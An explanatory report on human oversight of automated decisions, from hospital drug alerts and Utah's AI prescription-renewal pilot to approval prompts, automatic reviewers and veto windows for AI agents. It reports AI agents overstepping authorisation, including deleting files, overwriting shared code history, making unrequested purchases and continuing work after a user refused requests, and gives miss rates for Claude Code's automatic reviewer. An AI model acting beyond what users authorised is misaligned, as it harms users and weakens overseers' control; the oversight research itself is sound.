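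These accounts are anecdotal, and the trials can't separate the effect of typing from the effect of the extra seconds. Green's result suggests that a delay alone has some effect. Both probably matter, and both can wear off. Prescribers took 6.2 seconds to complete the emergency department's re-entry box at first and 4.0 seconds once they knew it well, perhaps because they typed faster or thought less.

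A clinician who has opened the wrong patient's record can also pass the re-entry check by copying the initials and age usually displayed at the top. Weatherford and colleagues describe the same problem with barcoded wristbands, which staff sometimes bypass by scanning a copy away from the bedside.

For an AI system that proposes drug doses, this suggests asking the doctor to enter the intended dose before seeing the AI's figure. A mismatch would expose an error by the doctor or the AI, whereas copying the AI's figure into a box would check only that the doctor had typed it correctly. None of these trials tested this design, and it would take up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

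### Blocking an order

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether requiring a response makes a warning more effective. The warning appeared when a clinician ordered both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common type of painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. The trial assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard passive alert or one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones, so requiring a response had no detectable benefit.

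The same research group had much more success with a nearly hard stop. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. The desired response was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians gave this response after 57.2% of the nearly hard stops, compared with 13.5% in the control group, which had the hospitals' usual safeguard of a call from a pharmacist.

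The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, none was harmed. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that the control group would be at an unfair disadvantage.

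The block fired 194 times and was followed by the desired response 111 times. At the control group's rate, there would have been about 26 such responses, so the block changed roughly 85 orders. It also caused four known delays, about one for every 21 changed orders. A dangerous bleed is worse than most delays, but most of the 85 patients would not have bled even if their orders had gone through unchanged.

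The outcome measure also favours the block, because the trial counted a desired response even if a patient needed both drugs and the doctor gave up on one. The 57.2% figure therefore includes at least some cases in which the block may have harmed the patient. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs and that the combination is sometimes justified, for example in people with HIV.

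### A way out in an emergency

Doctors need a way to override a hard stop because its designers can't foresee every patient. The trial made overriding deliberately inconvenient, which discourages careless overrides but also slows down a doctor with a good reason. The pharmacist's call, which the Philadelphia hospitals still used after the trial, partly avoids this problem because the pharmacist can ask about the patient and accept a good answer. But the call stopped far fewer orders than the block did. A hospital could combine the two by holding the order until a pharmacist releases it.

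The pharmacist must be reachable at any hour and have authority to release the order, or the doctor has no reliable way past the block. The pharmacist must also answer before the delay becomes unsafe for the patient. If the patient can't wait at all, the doctor needs to be able to proceed at once and explain afterwards. US hospitals already make such an exception to pharmacists' review of medication orders. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes it as applying when a patient is critically ill and waiting could cause harm.

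If a hard stop is too easy to bypass, it becomes a soft one, so somebody has to review how often staff bypass it. A high rate may mean that staff are abusing the bypass or that the block is wrong for many patients, and the reviewer has to look at the cases to tell which.

The way out of a block must also work when the software has a fault. During testing of the emergency department's re-entry box, a clinician who identified a patient incorrectly could not enter any orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team fixed the fault quickly, but in live use a typing mistake could have dangerously delayed the patient's orders.

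### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

With AI, the roles are often reversed, and the doctor checks what the software drafts. Many US clinics use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and the doctor has to approve each reply before it goes out. An inattentive doctor can still let an error through this approval gate.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, twenty primary-care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged.

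The simulation included only twenty doctors, too few to give a precise catch rate for ordinary practice, where a doctor may know the patient. Errors may also be harder to catch in ordinary practice, because a given kind of error may be much rarer than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on teenagers' portal messages in which the AI disclosed confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor looking for that error would have to read more than a hundred drafts on average to find one. Doctors doing this risk approval fatigue, as do software developers who approve an AI agent's actions.

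*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. So far, this editing may have given doctors some protection from missing errors, because they have to read a draft to rewrite it. As the drafts improve and need less editing, doctors will have less reason to read them closely, and the remaining errors may become harder to spot.

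### An AI system that interrupts the doctor

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult to review clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. Clinicians still write the notes and make the decisions themselves. An early version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit in the background.

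The system responds with green, yellow or red. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell on the screen that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. Even red is a soft stop, because the clinician can still reject the advice.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of its check right. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. The check now runs when the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next. Penda also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models, because good advice was of little use if it arrived after the decision.

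The team also had to prevent unnecessary alerts. At one point, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the half-written note, which could produce another red alert. Early versions flagged gaps in the patient's history that clinicians in a busy clinic could not realistically fill. Penda loosened the threshold for these gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with those who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. The two treatment figures imply that clinicians made treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without AI Consult and 48% with it, so most errors still occurred.

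Because the error rate is that high, AI Consult can interrupt often and still be useful. At the start of the study, 45% of visits produced a red response on the first check, and by the end 35% did. In a hospital where nearly every order is correct, alerts this frequent would be overwhelmingly false. The fall to 35% suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems that triggered the alerts.

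The results are encouraging, but the physicians judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. At follow-up, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model.

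AI Consult's apparent success also seems to conflict with Strom's first trial, in which requiring clinicians to respond to an alert achieved nothing. One plausible explanation is that Penda's alerts are specific to the visit and suggest an action, while the warfarin alert repeated a general warning. Another is Penda's effort to persuade clinicians to use the tool, since the benefit grew after that effort began.

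### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The company Doctronic began the pilot in January 2026 under an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules. When a patient asks for a renewal, the AI asks about side effects, other drugs and allergies before it recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It may renew only about 190 drugs, and it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

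The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases of progressively lighter physician review. The right-hand column shows what a physician who finds an error could still prevent.

| Phase | Physician review | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The faulty prescription |
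| 2 | Soon after the AI issues the prescription | Any doses the patient has not yet taken |
| 3 | A random sample | Mainly the same error in later patients |

Phase 1 is an approval gate. In phase 2, the AI acts before the physician's review, so the value of the review depends on how soon it happens. If a patient collects the drug after an hour and a physician reads the file the next day, the patient may already have taken the first dose. For many of these drugs, one extra dose does little damage, so a review within a day could still prevent most of the harm. By phase 3, physicians don't check most patients' renewals unless the AI refers the case or the patient or pharmacist asks for a physician.

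Accounts of phase 2 differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase 2. In that case, nine in ten patients would lose individual review one phase earlier than in Stanford's account.

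Even if physicians found no serious errors in the 250 renewals reviewed in phase 1, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Another 1,000 reviews without a serious error would lower that limit to about 0.24%. At a million renewals a year, a 0.24% rate would mean 2,400 serious errors a year.

### What the first results measure

Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI's recommendation. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

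For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and the second accepted all but about 22 of those. The 97% figure makes the AI look too good, because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. If the second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, there would probably have been some new objections. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, states that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

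Physicians' agreement with a system's recommendations is also a doubtful test of safety when the system is usually right. If Utah's reviewers caught only a third of faulty renewals, as the doctors in Biro's study did with faulty messages, the number of faulty renewals would be three times what the reviews suggest. The state could check how many errors reviewers catch by planting a few faulty recommendations during phase 1. It has begun an independent evaluation, which matters because Doctronic's own physicians supplied the first results.

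Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, or about 87 for every 1,000 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. The state is less eager to do so, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a comment that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a physician's time and may also leave a patient waiting without a drug.

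### Which checks should be compulsory

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but that reason applies only to phase 1. The ACP, which represents internal-medicine physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

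Critics were particularly concerned that the AI sees a patient's pharmacy history but may not see the full medical record. A pharmacy history shows which drugs the patient collected, but not whether their kidneys have begun to fail or a hospital told them last week to stop taking a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

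The memorandum nevertheless recommends a soft requirement. Doctronic would have to ask each patient for access to their record or offer a free video appointment, but a patient could decline both and still get the renewal. A hard requirement would exclude people who have no earlier record and decline the appointment, and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The office also argues that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with little information. The point about consistency is fair, but a pharmacist who knows the customer may notice something that an AI would miss in a text conversation.

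The memorandum proposes firmer controls for riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also need to see a physician at about day 90. This approach fits the findings of the alert studies better than a uniform warning would, because it reserves hard stops for the cases most likely to need them.

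Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the original prescriber, who might catch an error, receives no alert when the AI renews a prescription. Doctronic sends the renewal to a shared medication database, but a doctor will see it only if they look. A message to the prescriber would add another chance to intervene, although doctors who receive hundreds of such messages would soon stop reading them.

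About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase 1. The state's programme has grown to four AI pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the scrutiny that the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs. A new drug list or AI model could fail in ways that the first 250 reviews could not have revealed, so a substantial change should send the system back to phase 1.

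## Approval prompts for AI agents

Developers who approve an AI coding agent's actions have a more repetitive task than doctors who approve AI-drafted messages. A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, mostly for harmless actions such as running a test. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many such requests. In 2026, the maker of one coding agent and several independent researchers measured how often people still catch a harmful request.

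### How an approval gate works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up a project's old branches, which are parallel versions of its code. An approval gate handles the agent's work in five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes six branches from a server the whole team uses.
2. The agent's software compares the command with a list of rules. It blocks anything on the deny list and runs anything on the allow list.
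3. If no rule applies, the software pauses the agent and shows the developer a prompt.
4. The developer approves this command, approves all commands of its type, or refuses.
5. The software runs the command, or tells the agent that the developer refused.

The choice in step 4 to approve a whole type of command can disable much of the gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had either turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

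*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems.

Refusing a command doesn't always stop an agent from doing what the user objected to. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single command and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if an agent asked to delete branches from a shared server, the user could refuse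 that command or forbid the agent to delete anything from the server.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August. These figures may look like proof of carelessness, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate (the share of harmful requests that the user stops) and *f* the share of safe requests that the user refuses, perhaps because they would rather do something another way. Then:

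approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*)

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that users refuse 2% of the safe ones. An attentive user who catches 90% of harmful requests approves 97.1% of all requests, and an inattentive one who catches 10% approves 97.9%. The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the inattentive user lets through nine times as many harmful actions. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent, its mix of requests and the users' attention may all have changed.

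Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, so a user who clicks through routine prompts may still stop at a deletion. Finding out whether users do stop would require an experiment that shows them a harmful request.

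### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people using an AI agent would approve a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

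The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automatic reviewer, an AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

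The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, they refused only 6, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. The testers and the reviewer apparently tended to catch the same commands, so a company can't estimate the joint catch rate of human and automatic review by treating them as independent safeguards.

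Testers who encountered the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who encountered it after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even the early rate was low, which suggests that fatigue within a session was only part of the problem.

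The test may have understated how well people review approval prompts. The testers had no code to lose, whereas an employee whose mistake could delete a customer's data has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the automatic reviewer the default. The 13.6% figure is therefore better evidence that routine approval can fail badly than of how often working developers fail.

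People did much better in two independent experiments, described below, stopping 45% of unsafe requests in one and 60% of unrequested actions in the other. But those participants made only 12 or 18 decisions each, and they should have refused more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent. The participants and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to dangerous requests being rarer in Anthropic's test.

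Anthropic's data from real use support the result of its experiment, but they are weaker evidence. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the rates across all sessions could be very different.

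In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the automatic reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in this mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

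### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about. A developer can tell that "rewrite the login page" is the wrong task more easily than what a long shell command will delete. Users also see the plan once, at the start, when their attention is on the task.

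A user may reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they have changed their mind, and a plan is more likely than a single command to need changes. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since no work has been done. The thirteenfold difference therefore does not measure how much better people are at catching harm in plans. To compare plans and commands fairly, researchers would have to plant the same harmful step in each and count how many people stopped it.

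Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI asks the user to approve both the overall plan and certain individual actions. It writes the plan in ordinary language, and the user can edit it and must accept it before the agent acts (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). As the agent works, a separate check uses a classification of each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. An AI model judges the possibly irreversible actions case by case, so the user sees prompts mainly for actions that would be hard to undo. The first approval lets the user check whether the agent has understood the task, and the later ones cover steps whose danger may not have been clear from the plan.

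Long tasks may need checks between the plan and the result. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes a 30-step task without a mistake only about 40% of the time. An error in the third step can also spoil the 27 that follow. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, based on how long each check takes and how much work the user would have to redo. In a test, 48 people tried both these intermediate checks and checking only at the end. They finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them.

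These savings are in time, and saving time is a different goal from preventing harm. A checkpoint that catches a wrong hotel booking may come ten steps after the agent has sent an email that nobody can unsend. Each irreversible action needs its own approval gate, regardless of the checkpoint schedule.

Some developers already divide their attention in this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. The developers also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This can save hours of reading, but a test of the login page won't show whether the agent deleted a colleague's branch.

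### Showing what an action will do

Even a careful user may approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The user can recognise the mistake only by connecting the file with the step in which the agent copied the invoices and with their own instruction.

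The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
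| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

In the last version, the prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's rule, so the user still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the effect made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either version. A single sentence may not be enough to explain a file that has passed through several intermediate copies.

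Giving users the agent's full record is a poor alternative. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that such records were long and slow to check, and that participants missed small errors with large effects. A better layout can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, as happened with an interface designed to expose errors in research cited by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

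Better prompts also take longer to read. The best version in the experiment took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. At that volume, users would probably start to skim the detailed prompts too. Explaining each action properly is therefore practical only if a company asks users to approve few of them.

### Sorting actions by risk

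Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and report that many such agents make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and letting an AI model decide. Risk sorting combines the two approaches. It lets harmless actions run, checks the rest automatically and sends a few to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether it could be undone.

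Claude Code's automatic mode first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and any that the user's narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and actions on outside services, goes to the automatic reviewer.

The reviewer is an AI model that works in two stages. It first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, set to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it with a plausible justification.

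Anthropic measured how often safe actions were blocked and how often harmful ones were missed. It estimated the rate of blocked safe actions from 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. To measure missed harm, it used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| Stage | Safe actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
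| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false stops from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 safe actions, but it also releases some harmful actions the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a reviewer that blocked one safe action in twelve would make the agent frustrating to use.

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The rate is higher than the 11% of commands the reviewer missed in the later experiment with testers. That experiment used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the agents in these 52 cases were trying to help and went too far. Anthropic may also have improved the reviewer before the later experiment.

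In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the reviewer takes the vague request as permission. A person can make the same mistake about someone else's instructions, but the user knows what they meant, which is a good reason to ask them when an instruction is ambiguous and the action is hard to reverse.

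### When the automatic reviewer hands over to a person

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so the user usually doesn't have to do anything. False stops therefore cause little disruption, which matters because they probably outnumber the real catches. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would block about 8 of them along with 40 safe actions, so five out of six blocks would be false stops. If every block interrupted users, they would soon learn to dismiss the interruptions.

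Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, so nobody can approve its actions, the software ends the process. The first limit responds to an agent that keeps trying to do something the reviewer won't allow. The second will interrupt even a harmless agent that works for long enough. If 0.4% of all its actions, checked or unchecked, are wrongly blocked, it would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions.

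The user who takes over may not have followed the session for hours and, like supervisors of other automated systems, may have lost track of what is happening. A useful prompt would list what the agent tried, why the reviewer blocked it and what the agent has already changed. Making the user approve commands one at a time again would recreate the conditions in which the testers did so badly.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. Its engineers say the automatic mode is not a suitable replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure. The testers in the experiment caught little, but they were answering routine prompts, while Anthropic is recommending deliberate review of a few important actions. The advice makes sense if these reviews are rare and reviewers have enough time and can see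 the action's effects. No experiment has yet measured the catch rate under those conditions.

In automatic mode, some actions stay blocked however the automatic reviewer classifies the user's intentions. For example, the reviewer should never approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside site. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command by hand.

An independent experiment suggests that sorting actions by risk reduces the burden on people without improving their judgment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's requests, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse each action. For another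 group, an AI model let eight safe actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the second 53.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sorting cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and the average time from 142 to 120 seconds. Seven of the ten remaining prompts were for actions the user had never requested, yet people approved nearly half of those seven. Some of these approvals were not mistakes in the ordinary sense, because most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the second group still approved about 40% of the overreaching actions.

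### Asking people to judge first

An "Allow this?" prompt makes approval the easiest response. A judgement-first design makes users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, is the best-known test of this idea and studied several ways of interrupting automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such interruptions reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more dependably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision. People found the most effective designs the most frustrating.

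*AI Watchdog* also describes a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A design that works only for people who already like checking things would offer little protection in an ordinary workplace.

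Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, a second had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions. Participants could see the AI's work before they answered, which a true judgement-first design would not allow.

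People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people who had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption group was less accurate than the group with no questions. The experiment shows that the kind of question can matter, but it does not show that adding questions helps. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose a design from user feedback would have picked the less effective one.

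Users can also judge first by setting rules before the agent starts. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreaching actions (40%). They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action.

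It is unclear why people in the third group approved more. They may have trusted the agent to stay within the rules they had set. Their approvals are also hard to compare with those of the other groups, because they saw prompts only for actions that their own rules sent to them. Yan recruited extra participants for this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap in overall blocking was similar among the earlier participants, who were all randomly assigned. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so this feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

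The broad categories made it hard for participants to commit. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, along with the lounge pass. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for reading private data, even though nobody needed the agent to read any that day. People seem reluctant to give up a choice they might want later.

A more specific commitment could be easier to make and enforce. Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete expired customer records and first enters the number they expect it to delete, about 200. If the agent then proposes a command that would delete 48,000, the software can block it and show both figures. Like re-entering a patient's details, this makes the user recall what they intended, but the software makes the comparison, so the check does not depend on anyone reading the prompt. The manager needs a reasonable estimate for this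 to work.

### What consumer agents ask people to confirm

Companies that sell personal agents to the public have tended to require confirmation only for a few consequential actions. The *Operator System Card* describes how OpenAI sorted the agent's actions by how severe a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator had to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, also paused for confirmation.

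OpenAI launched its current personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*) and added a way for them to pay in November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) states that every purchase requires the user's approval and a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent receives a payment token instead of the card number, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. The service began with US subscribers to the Pro plan.

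This prompt avoids several of the problems with shell commands. It appears less often and shows the consequence in terms any shopper understands. The fingerprint proves who approved the purchase, but not that they checked it. In Yan's experiment, about a third of the people who judged every action approved the unrequested lounge pass, and a similar share approved $12 of travel insurance, although the prompts showed the price. The money was imaginary, and people may check a charge to their own card more carefully.

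OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase to their agents over time. If it eventually removes the check for some purchases, users will have to decide in advance what an agent may buy. Yan's results suggest that broad categories would work poorly for this. Yan proposes that software learn narrower rules from repeated decisions and ask the user to confirm them. For example, an agent could reorder groceries from one shop up to a weekly limit but still ask before buying from a new one. Past approvals alone are not enough evidence for such a rule because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, people may have clicked "allow" out of fatigue.

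## Delays in which a person can cancel an action

Approval prompts hold up an agent's work until the user answers. With a veto window, the system announces an action and carries it out when a timer ends, unless the user cancels the action first.

### Setting up a veto window

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00 the agent processes a $40,000 invoice that lists a new bank account for the supplier, and it schedules the payment for 11:00. The finance manager gets a message showing the supplier, the amount, the old and new account numbers, and a cancel button. The payment goes through at 11:00 unless the manager cancels it.

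An hour is plenty if the manager sees the message at once and needs ten minutes to phone the supplier, but it is too short if the manager is in a meeting the whole time. The response-time formula used for the infusion pump gives a minimum for one alert to one available person. The cancellation window must also cover the time the message sits unread.

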